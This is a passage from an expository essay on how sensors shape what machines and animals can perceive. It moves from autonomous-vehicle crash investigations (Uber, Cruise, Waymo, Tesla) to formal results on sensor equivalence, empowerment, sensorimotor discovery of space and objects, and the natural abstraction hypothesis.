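At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman, whom it classified as a stationary object. But she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked, and only emergency braking or steering could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but the operator was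 streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to Uber, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled other people. But if the result is right, the sensor data contained enough information to recognise her, and the old software failed to use it.

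### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi ran her over, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about six metres, dragging her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review with many passages blacked out. Exponent also relied on data and documents from Cruise, but its findings are unflattering to the company.

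The taxi's software had done far better than Uber's at tracking a pedestrian as the same person over time. It detected the woman 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, correctly labelled her a pedestrian and gave her an identity number. It kept the same number for her while she crossed one street, waited at the corner and stepped out into the next.

The Nissan then carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the taxi's software began to lose her label and her track. A person on a car's roof is hard to pick out for any system that groups things by common motion, because she and the car move together. The software last labelled her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. After that it detected only an unknown object and "occupied space" ahead. This made the taxi brake, but too late. Exponent concluded that a human driver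 would probably have hit her too.

The woman was lying on the road, and just before the impact the taxi's lidars had a view of only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software located a collision using the last tracked position of the object involved, which in this case wrongly put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software rejected that lane as a stopping place.

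Losing her position made a difference at this stage, but losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because after a collision the software handled pedestrians and unknown objects the same way.

A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was underneath. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't label or track them. One of Kathleen Akins's tests for representing an object was keeping it in mind while not perceiving it. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and had just registered a collision, yet it didn't infer that she was still there. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

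Her body was resisting the taxi's movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after it had hit her. The wheel sensors had registered the effect of a person outside the taxi, but the software treated the cause as part of the taxi.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the fault could occur when a car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path. Koopman (2024) adds that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Cruise issued another recall in August 2024, this time for unexpected braking. NHTSA reports that the software could wrongly predict how road users following close behind would move, and that the sensors could become less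 precise when someone was very near.

### Investigations and recalls in 2026

In January 2026, a car run by the robotaxi company Waymo, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but still struck her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. But cameras and lidar both need a clear line of sight, so a child hidden from one by an SUV is usually hidden from the other, and adding a different sensor helps only if it doesn't share that blind spot.

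After the impact, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost at once and moved to the kerb only after a remote worker gave it directions. This was much safer than the automatic manoeuvre in San Francisco, but one collision can't show that the whole industry has changed.

Waymo's other recent failures have more to do with interpreting things on the road than with detecting them. In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways only days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

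*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars drove past the buses rather than into them, so they had probably detected a large vehicle. They failed to follow the rule that a stopped school bus can require other traffic to wait. A sharper sensor wouldn't supply that rule, just as it wouldn't distinguish sterile tongue depressors from non-sterile ones in Agre and Horswill's hospital.

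Cases in which a car reacts to a road user who isn't there are harder to find in the public record. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July, citing the low hazard it had found. Some of the cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, but braking alone doesn't show what the software identified ahead. A car that brakes needlessly on an empty road doesn't hit anyone, so it is much less likely to prompt a crash investigation than one that fails to detect a pedestrian.

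### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

In May 2021, Tesla announced that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models and relying on cameras. NHTSA is now investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

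In November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit and killed a 71-year-old woman at high speed in Arizona. She had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had failed to detect ordinary road conditions that were impairing its cameras, or had not given drivers enough time to react. Tesla says it has since improved its cameras and software.

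A camera blinded by the sun records no pedestrian, just like a camera pointed at an empty road. If the software can't distinguish the two cases, it may treat the road as clear when the camera has failed, much as bats mistook a metal plate that returned no echo for a gap in a wall.

Radar should help in these conditions because glare doesn't affect it, and fog droplets and dust grains are so much smaller than its wavelength that most of the signal passes through. Lidar also works in the dark, but fog, dust and car exhaust reflect its pulses, so it is a less reliable backup for a camera in fog.

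快科技 reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, acknowledged in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, though he thought no available radar was good enough. In public, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, he has argued that conflicting readings from several sensors confuse the system and create more risk than relying on one kind of sensor.

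The Tempe crash gives Musk's argument some support. Uber's car had all three kinds of sensor, and the software lost track of the woman's speed when the lidar took over from the radar. But Uber dealt with the problem without having to remove a sensor, by making the software store an object's past positions.

Crash figures can't yet settle the matter. Nine crashes mean little unless we know how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have caused crashes to be undercounted. Outsiders don't always see the data that exist. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company confirmed driver assistance was engaged in a crash that killed a man, but that its crash data were redacted. Comparing Tesla with Waymo wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors either, because the companies also use different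 software and Tesla's system relies on a driver to supervise it.

A better test would replay the same drives through two versions of one system, one trained with radar and one without. Tesla may already have done something similar. NHTSA has demanded the test records and data behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It set a deadline of 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day if Tesla missed it.

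## Mathematical results on what a change of sensor alters

In a mathematical model we can change the sensor and keep everything else the same, which we can't do when we compare Tesla with Waymo. But someone has to decide beforehand what states the world can be in, and the results hold only for those states.

### An Umwelt as a set of distinctions

In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) modeled Uexküll's functional cycle as a loop of probabilities. The state of the world affects the probabilities of different sensor readings. The agent acts on its readings and memory, and its action affects the probabilities of future states. Two states are the same for the agent if every sequence of actions would lead to the same readings with the same probabilities from either state. The agent's Umwelt consists of all the distinctions it can make between states in this way.

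Suppose a room is always in one of four states. It contains a sleeping dog, a walking dog, a warm pipe or only an empty floor. One agent has a warmth sensor and another has a motion sensor. Either agent can make a noise, which wakes the dog if it is asleep.

| State of the room | Warmth sensor, before or after the noise | Motion sensor before the noise | Motion sensor after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
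| Sleeping dog | Warm | Still | Moving |
| Walking dog | Warm | Moving | Moving |
| Warm pipe | Warm | Still | Still |
| Empty floor | Cold | Still | Still |

The warmth sensor separates only the empty floor from the rest. Without the noise, the motion sensor separates only the walking dog from the rest. With the noise, the motion-sensing agent can also tell the sleeping dog from the pipe, because only the dog gets up. The noise doesn't help the warmth-sensing agent, since a dog is warm whether it is asleep or awake.

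Ay and Löhr describe an Umwelt as a *sigma-algebra*, a complete collection of the yes-or-no questions about the world that the agent can settle. It is complete because an agent that can settle a question can also settle its opposite, and if it can settle several questions, it can also settle whether the answer to at least one of them is yes. The warmth-sensing agent can settle whether the room is warm and whether it is cold. Its collection also includes two trivial questions, one always answered yes and the other always answered no.

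The motion-sensing agent with the noise sorts the states into three groups: sleeping dog, walking dog, and pipe or floor. Each combination of groups makes a question, so the agent has 2³ = 8 questions. In a world with only four states, listing the groups would work as well as using a sigma-algebra. Sigma-algebras are useful when the world varies continuously, as a dog's position does.

One of those eight questions is whether there is a dog in the room. The warmth-sensing agent can't answer it because it confuses the dog with the pipe, and the motion-sensing agent couldn't either if it kept quiet. So the motion-sensing agent can use the category "dog" only because it can do something that dogs respond to.

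The definition also lets us work out which distinctions two agents share. These two agents share none, apart from the trivial questions, even if both are right about everything they detect. The warmth-sensing agent can tell whether the floor is empty, but the motion-sensing agent can't, because it confuses the empty floor with the pipe. Everything the motion-sensing agent can find out depends on telling one warm state from another, which the warmth-sensing agent can't do. If they pooled their readings, however, they could identify all four states.

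How much an agent gains by acting depends on what would happen anyway. If the dog sometimes wakes by itself, an agent with a motion sensor could stay silent, wait and eventually make the same distinction. So a passive observer can have a rich Umwelt if the world around it changes on its own. An agent with no working sensor can't distinguish anything, even if it acts.

Two states can also count as different even if a single try rarely tells them apart. If a noise wakes a sleeping dog only one time in ten, the dog and a pipe still lead to different probabilities. But an agent that made 20 noises would still have a 12 per cent chance of mistaking the sleeping dog for the pipe.

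The model sorts states of the whole room, so it doesn't show where the dog's body ends and the floor begins. Nothing in the mathematics makes "is there a dog?" more important than the agent's other seven questions. One of these is whether the room contains either a walking dog or a pipe or an empty floor, which the agent can answer equally well.

### Comparing one sensor with another

Roboticists use a similar idea to rank sensors. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* describes how Steven LaValle represents a sensor by the way it divides the states of the world into groups. One sensor is finer than another if it makes all the other's divisions and perhaps more. A thermometer that shows degrees is finer than a light that comes on above 30 °C.

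Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* that a finer sensor can *simulate* a coarser one, meaning that a fixed rule converts the finer sensor's readings into the coarser sensor's. Two sensors are equivalent if they divide the states in the same way, even if they work by different physics.

Tiwari and colleagues use this to compare touch sensors with sensors that measure distance. Suppose a robot has a spring-loaded rod 30 centimetres long. If a wall pushes the tip in by 10 centimetres, the wall must be 20 centimetres away, and a laser rangefinder would give the same distance. Unlike a laser with the same reach, the rod can't distinguish a wall that just touches its tip from one farther away, because it reads zero in both cases. A contact switch on the tip removes this ambiguity, and the two sensors then divide the robot's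 possible positions in the same way.

The rod and the laser are equivalent only if every wall is opaque. If the list of states includes a glass wall, the rod will stop at the glass, but the laser may pass through it. Whether two sensors are equivalent therefore depends on the list of states, and a longer list can always include a state that distinguishes them.

Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) notes that refinement gives only a partial order. For example, the warmth sensor and the motion sensor can't be ranked because each makes a division that the other misses. The same is true of an elephantnose fish's eyes and its electric sense, since only the eyes detect the red jelly shapes and only the electric sense detects a buried larva.

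Ranking sensors alone also leaves out action, which mattered so much in the room with the dog. According to *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021), Jason O'Kane had earlier ranked whole robots by whether one could emulate another using both its sensors and its movements. The paper argues that a finer sensor isn't always better, for example where privacy matters. A fall detector in a care home should register that somebody has fallen, but perhaps not identify them.

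An agent's memory also affects what it can tell apart. After the motion-sensing agent wakes the dog with a noise, its sensor gives the same reading as if the dog had been walking all along. To know that the dog was asleep, the agent has to remember that the room was still before the noise. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* therefore classifies histories, where a history is everything a robot has sensed and done so far. The robot's designer decides which histories it must tell apart for a task. The paper then looks for the smallest set of internal states that preserves those distinctions and that the robot can keep up to date.

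A robot that only has to find out whether there is a dog needs just two internal states, one for "nothing has moved yet" and one for "something has moved". This robot would forget whether the dog had been asleep. Two robots with identical sensors and different tasks could therefore end up with different categories, even if each had the smallest memory that its task allows.

### Distinctions that give an agent control

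Instead of having a designer set the task, some researchers let the agent look for distinctions that increase its control over what it senses. They measure this control by *empowerment*, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced:

empowerment = the most information that an agent's action can carry to its own later sensor reading

Empowerment is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the room with the sleeping dog, the motion-sensing agent has one bit of empowerment, because it can choose whether its next reading will be "moving" or "still". In the other three states it has none. The warmth-sensing agent never has any, because making a noise never changes what it senses.

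An agent may need to know the state of the world for its actions to be of any use to it. Suppose a push button switches a landing light on if it is off and off if it is on. Someone who knows whether the light is already on can decide whether it will be on next, but someone who doesn't know can't tell from the light afterwards whether the button was pressed. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) discusses a mathematical equivalent, in which knowing the previous state raises empowerment from zero to its maximum.

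*Empowerment* (2013) points out that an agent generally can't distinguish every state of its environment. But *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that a sensor allows the highest possible empowerment if it separates the states in which the agent's actions have different effects. The motion-sensing agent would gain no control from distinguishing the pipe from the floor, because a noise has no effect on either. An agent can ignore differences that don't change what its actions do, which suggests why the narrow selection of cues that Uexküll described can be enough.

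Capdepuy tested whether an agent could construct useful distinctions for itself. A simulated agent moved up, down, left or right on an eight-by-eight grid surrounded by a wall. Its sensor registered only which sides of its current square had a wall. Thirty-six of the 64 squares had no wall beside them, so they all gave the same reading.

The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A search program then looked for a memory with six states, which the agent would update after each step from its last action and its new reading. The program scored each candidate by how much empowerment the agent would have if it knew which state its memory was in. Nothing in the program specified that the agent lived on a grid or that position mattered.

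In the best memory that the program found, the internal states corresponded to rough areas of the grid, with a state for almost every corner. This memory raised the agent's empowerment from 0.25 to 0.42 bits. So the agent came to distinguish places that its sensor couldn't separate, because its actions had different effects in each.

Capdepuy also ran the search with a faster scoring method that only estimated empowerment. This usually led to similar memories, but the best one divided the grid only from left to right and raised empowerment to 0.53 bits. Capdepuy traced the difference to chance. Left and right movements happened to look slightly more useful than the others in the random data, which biased the estimate towards them.

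This is modest evidence against convergence. The two searches divided the grid differently, even though they used the same sensor, body and grid and differed only in scoring method and random sampling. But six states are very few for 64 squares. An agent with a larger memory could keep track of both directions, which would leave less room for the divisions to differ.

The method can also find a distinction that involves an object. Capdepuy describes earlier work by Klyubin with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in which the search produced a memory that registered whether a book was in front of the robot. The book presumably mattered because it changed what happened when the robot moved. A box in the same place might have had the same effect on the memory, so the result doesn't mean the robot picked out a book.

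### What stays the same when the sensors change

The results so far show how sensors can make agents disagree, but a theorem from 2003 identifies something on which they must agree. *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* (Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, 2003) describes a hypothetical program connected to an unknown body. The program sends motor commands and receives sensor readings, but has no information about what any of them mean.

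Readings depend on the sensor, but the same movements can leave the readings of different sensors unchanged. Suppose a single bulb lights a dark room. Two light meters of different makes will show different numbers at the same spot. But if you move either meter around the bulb at a fixed distance, always pointing it at the bulb, its reading won't change.

A change to the agent and its environment is *invisible* if it leaves every sensor reading the same. Philipona and colleagues proved that any two sets of sensors have the same invisible changes if and only if a one-to-one recoding turns the readings of one into the readings of the other. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a recoding, but rounding to the nearest ten degrees isn't, because different temperatures can round to the same number.

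The theorem therefore applies to a new sensor only if that sensor gives access to the same information as the old one. The warmth sensor and the motion sensor don't meet this condition. The motion sensor can detect that the pipe has replaced the walking dog, but the warmth sensor can't, so no recoding could turn one sensor's readings into the other's. The theorem nearly restates LaValle's idea that sensors are equivalent if they divide the states in the same way. It can't show that a bat and an electric fish agree about anything, because their senses carry different information.

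A program that knows nothing about space can use invisible changes to discover it. If a rat moves its head one centimetre to the left and everything around it also moves one centimetre to the left, its sensors register no change. So the program can look for changes in its readings that it can produce by moving and that the environment can also produce.

Philipona and colleagues tested this on a simulated rat's head with 90 sensors: 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, a loudness sensor in each ear and four whiskers on each side. The simulation mixed their signals at random into 300 inputs, so the program had no information about which signals came from the eyes. It also mixed the controls for the head, eyes, pupils and eyelids into 300 motor outputs. The rat's environment consisted of nine light sources.

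First, the program sent out random commands while the lights stayed still, and its inputs changed in 14 independent ways. The rat had 16 controls, but in each eye narrowing the pupil had the same effect as lowering the eyelid, so only 14 of the controls had independent effects.

Next, the rat kept still while the lights moved. Nine lights can each move in three directions, and the program found 27 independent changes.

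If the rat's changes and the lights' changes had nothing in common, there would be 41 between them. The program found only 35, so:

14 + 27 − 35 = 6

These six are the changes that the rat and its environment can both produce. A rigid body can move in six independent ways, by shifting along three directions and turning around three axes. The program found these six without being told that space has three dimensions. Blinking isn't among them, because no movement of the lights has the same effect. Nor is the movement of one light by itself, because the rat can't reproduce that effect by moving its head.

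The program could also work out which motor commands produced the six changes. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands also made the eyes swivel and the eyelids open and close. The program couldn't yet separate shifts from turns. *Is there something out there?* (2003), by three of the same researchers, describes a procedure that recovers only the number of dimensions.

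The result depends on having enough sensors. Philipona and colleagues assume that when the rat keeps still, different changes in the environment always change its readings differently. A rat with only its ears would receive two numbers, which can't change in six independent ways, let alone 27. A turtle with only a magnetic sense would also receive too few numbers, since three are enough to describe the direction and strength of the field at any place.

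If a bat and a lidar both had rich enough information, though, this method should lead each to the same six movements, even if their readings had nothing else in common. They would converge without human labels, but only on how things can move, and neither would learn from this what the things are.

### Why the agent has to move

Later work made clearer why a program can't discover space from its sensor readings alone. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2015) describes a toy agent with two light sensors that slides along a line among five lights. As it slides, its pair of readings traces a curve. If somebody rearranges the lights, the same slide produces a completely different curve, and the readings don't show that the agent has been to the same places.

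A second toy agent has two motors that move it along the same line. Suppose each motor extends part of an arm. Extending the first part by two centimetres and the second by three puts the sensors in the same place as extending the first by three and the second by two. The two commands give matching readings under any arrangement of the lights, so the agent can treat them as leading to one place, even though the readings there keep changing.

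The researchers then simulated a robot arm with a retina at the end. By grouping motor commands in this way, the agent recovered the positions the retina could take on a plane and the directions it could point in.

*Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) uses a related idea to separate changes of position from other changes. If an object moves left, an agent can restore its earlier sensor reading by moving left too. If the object changes colour, no ordinary movement restores the earlier reading. So an agent can work out that position is different from colour without knowing what either is.

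This depends on what the agent can do. An agent with an adjustable coloured lamp might also be able to cancel some changes of colour, and might then separate space from everything else differently.

### From space to objects

Philipona and colleagues named finding objects in this way as their ultimate goal. Laflaquière and Hemion (2015) attempted this in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*. They define an object as a set of readings that the agent can predict from one another. For example, someone who sees the cap of a familiar bottle can predict that they will see the label when they look down, whether the bottle is in the kitchen or the garden.

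The first simulated world was a row of 150 cells, each containing a number from 1 to 10. The object was a strip of 40 cells that moved around but kept the same numbers. The agent could read three neighbouring cells at a time and knew how far it moved between readings. After each change to the world, it checked which of its earlier predictions still held.

After 350 changes, the readings fell into two groups. Within each group, every reading reliably predicted the others. One group came from the object and the other from the background, which had also stayed the same. When the background had a 5 per cent chance of changing each time, only the object remained predictable. In a second world, a grid of 50 cells by 50, the agent found all three square objects the researchers had placed there. However, the researchers told the program how many groups to look for.

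Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, removed that help. Their world was a 20-by-20 grid of cells, each with one of three values. It contained two objects, between five and seven cells across, which sometimes moved or disappeared. The agent looked through a 3-by-3-cell window and took 30 million random steps. The objects had the same random mixture of values as the background, so nobody could have found them in a single snapshot.

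The program worked out for itself that there were two objects and a background. Given a small patch of an object, it could predict the rest. Le Hir and colleagues then changed the conditions to find out when this would fail:

| Condition | Objects that the researchers placed | Objects that the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard world | 2 | 2 |
| The background never changes | 2 | 3, including the background |
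| The two objects always move together | 2 | 1 |
| The two objects are identical | 2 | 1 |
| The objects are smaller than the agent's window | 2 | None |
| The agent keeps no record of its own movements | 2 | None clearly |

The agent also failed when the world contained five or more objects, because the objects kept hiding one another. It still succeeded when one of its actions turned both objects by 90 degrees, so the method doesn't require an agent that only observes.

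Some of the failures are reasonable. If two things always move together, an agent that has never seen them apart has no reason to count them as two. The agent could count objects as one even if they didn't touch, because it didn't assume that the parts of an object are next to each other. People similarly count a pair of glasses as one thing. But an agent that tracked one of two things before they joined, as the taxi in San Francisco tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, has good reason to keep counting them as two.

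The agent couldn't use position to tell the two identical objects apart, because it had no memory of where it was. Strawson's listener has the same problem with two ice-cream vans playing the same jingle. Le Hir and colleagues suggest that memory and a notion of position could solve this. The work on discovering space suggests that an agent could acquire that notion by itself, but these simulations didn't combine the two.

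The most direct evidence about sensors comes from the small objects. When an object was smaller than the window, every reading mixed part of it with the changing background, and the agent found no pattern. An agent with the same learning method but a smaller window might have found both objects in the same world, so the size of a sensor's window can change how many objects an agent counts. Le Hir and colleagues think combining several small windows could overcome this problem.

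Laflaquière and Hemion argue that their definition of an object works for any sensor, such as one for sight or touch. Their experiments don't test this, because the program would do the same thing whether the numbers in the cells stood for brightness or texture.

A better test would give two agents sensors that divide the cells differently. One could read each number exactly, while the other registered only whether it was odd or even. The second agent would confuse many patches that the first could tell apart, and it might merge two objects or miss one. If it still found the same objects after enough exploration, that would be good evidence that objects can survive a loss of information, a case the theorem about recoding doesn't cover.

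Even that test would cover only bodies. The objects in both studies moved at random or, in one test, turned when the agent turned them. None of them sensed anything or acted toward a goal. To find out whether systems with different sensors pick out the same agents, researchers would have to add something that senses and acts, like the dog that gets up when it hears a noise.

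## The dispute over whether different observers converge on the same agents

Most of the argument over whether different observers would identify the same agents is part of a wider argument about concepts. That wider argument centres on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. An *abstraction* here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some abstractions are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of thinking systems should converge on using them.

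Wentworth's usual example is a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and no observer could follow them all. But the air's temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict almost everything anyone could predict about its behaviour a moment later. Wentworth thinks an alien who studied air would arrive at the same few quantities. If "dog" is natural in the same way, very different observers should arrive at it too, provided they are capable enough.

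### The objection from sensors

In a 2024 exchange, Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether pressure would be useful to an observer who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale effects, such as whether a tyre is flat.

Wentworth thought it would. Collisions quickly magnify differences too small for the observer to measure, so whatever the observer cares about, it can't predict where the molecule will be a little later any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow.

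Soto replied that the best summary then depends on the measurements. An observer with different sensors would start from different distinctions and might summarise them differently. Wentworth agreed, so both accept that an observer's abstractions depend on its sensors, at least at first. It remains open whether that dependence lasts.

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the same problem with an example of two systems that look at the same view, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore. If only the first learns the concept "blue", a defender of the hypothesis would probably blame the second system's camera rather than the hypothesis.

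The post argues that defenders would have to make similar exceptions for systems with different surroundings, different goals, or different limits on memory and computing. Once they exclude all these cases, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a hypothetical game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square. If neither has enough memory to treat every pixel separately, the first would probably learn the concept "top half" and the second "rim", although both see the whole grid.

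One commenter replied that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict what the other was about to flip, and so would have a reason to learn the other's categories. This argument applies better to agents than to most other things, such as lamp posts, which have no categories of their own. A dog's behaviour depends on what the dog can tell apart, so anyone who wants to predict it has to learn something about its Umwelt. But a moth can escape many bats by diving when it hears loud ultrasound, without learning anything about how bats hunt.

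### Whether instruments remove the difference

In a comment on the post, Wentworth wrote that systems can converge without similar sensors, but that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

Similarly, the system with the black-and-white camera could hold a piece of blue glass in front of the lens, which would keep blue objects fairly bright and darken red ones. By comparing the views with and without the glass, it could learn to sort objects by colour without a colour sensor. Instruments work this way whenever something an observer can't sense affects something it can. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 because a thermometer warmed up when he placed it just beyond the red end of a spectrum.

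Another commenter on the post brought up Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak. Some deafblind people can follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Touch can evidently support concepts that most people acquire by sight and hearing. But Keller learned categories from people who could see and hear, much as the radio network RF-Pose was trained with a camera, so her case doesn't show which categories she would have formed alone.

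Human science is weak evidence about boundaries for the same reason. A thermal camera turns warmth into colours on a screen, and the viewer already knows what a dog looks like. When a dog gets up, it leaves a warm patch on the ground that stays in the image for a while. The viewer can see that there is no second dog. An observer that sensed only heat would have to work this out, perhaps from the way such patches fade and never move.

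Observers also don't always use the distinctions they can make. Biologists learned to read the dance by which honeybees direct one another to flowers, but *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that this took years of deliberate study. People who don't study bees have no use for the dance. The post argues that it is misleading to call convergence natural if observers share a concept only when one of them sets out to learn the other's.

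Wentworth thinks capable observers will end up using natural abstractions whatever their goals, because they can't otherwise reason correctly with little computation. An observer could reason correctly about a gas by tracking every molecule, but this would take a huge amount of computation. If it instead used categories that don't fit the world, it would make mistakes.

Soto accepted much of this. He suggested that observers who can build instruments will keep adding distinctions, because extra distinctions sometimes prove useful, and that the peculiarities of their original senses will gradually matter less. Both men expected an observer's starting point to have little lasting effect. Soto said he would like a more quantitative argument for this, but neither man offered one.

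Even if Wentworth is right, his reply covers only observers that can build instruments or do something equivalent. He expects weaker observers to use only some of the natural abstractions, and to choose more similar ones when their senses and goals are similar. Ticks, bats and most robots are weak in this sense. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with nearly everything Uexküll wrote about animals, but not with his view that scientists would never agree.

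Wentworth thinks natural abstractions form a discrete set, so he predicts that weak observers may choose different abstractions but shouldn't use a continuous range in between. For example, one robot might treat a dog as a unit, and another might treat the dog and its lead as a unit. If a hundred robots with slightly different sensors each drew the dog's boundary in a slightly different place, that would be evidence against his prediction.

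The hypothesis could become impossible to disprove, because a defender can always say that two observers who disagree aren't yet capable enough. Wentworth says he would count it as false if generally capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. To apply this test fairly, researchers would have to measure each system's capability, for example by how well it predicts and controls its surroundings, before comparing the systems' concepts.

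### When one observer's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when two observers' concepts must match. In their setup, the observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*, but the two latents may be completely different. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is.

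It uses three conditions. *Agreement on observables* means that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of readings. *Mediation* means that a latent explains everything the two observables have in common, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one observable from the other:

P(*X₁*, *X₂* | latent) = P(*X₁* | latent) × P(*X₂* | latent)

*Redundancy* means that you can work out the latent from either observable alone. A latent that meets the second and third conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer in either half of a container gives the same temperature, and once you know it, learning the exact state of one half gives you almost no further information about the other.

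Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be certain of a translation if and only if her latent is natural. To prove the "if" direction, note that Bob's latent must contain everything the two observables share, because it explains everything they share. If Alice's latent can be read from either observable, it is part of what they share, so Bob's latent must contain it.

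The other half follows from Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could choose the whole of *X₁* or the whole of *X₂*, since each trivially satisfies mediation. To allow for both choices, Alice needs a latent that she could read from either variable alone.

The following application to a lidar and a heat camera is not Wentworth and Lorell's. Let *X₁* be a lidar scan of a garden at night and *X₂* an image from a heat camera. A dog stands in one of four squares, each equally likely, and its coat is either black or white. Both sensors always reveal the right square. The lidar also distinguishes the coats, because black fur returns less of its light, but the coats look the same in the heat image.

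| Alice's latent | Can she read it from the lidar alone? | Can she read it from the heat camera alone? | Does it explain everything the readings share? | Is it natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's square | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The coat's colour | Yes | No | No | No |
| The square and the colour | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If Bob uses the heat image itself as his latent, Alice can translate "the dog is in the north-east square" into his terms, but not "the dog is black". If the dog sometimes lies down, its posture changes both readings, and the square alone no longer explains everything the readings share. The natural latent would then have to include the dog's posture, which each sensor would have to reveal.

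The theorem also covers approximate cases. Four equally likely squares amount to two bits of uncertainty. Suppose the heat camera is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and then shows one of the other three squares at random. Its image leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the square. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound doubles this, so knowing Bob's latent would leave at most about 0.2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If the camera were wrong 30 per cent of the time, the bound would be about 2.7 bits, which guarantees nothing because there were only two bits of uncertainty to begin with.

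In this example, Alice and Bob each have both sensors. If Alice had only the lidar and Bob only the heat camera, they would have no shared observables to predict, and the theorem wouldn't apply. That wouldn't mean they must disagree. Each could still work out the dog's square, but the theorem gives neither of them a reason to use it as a category. A bat and an electric fish are in the same position.

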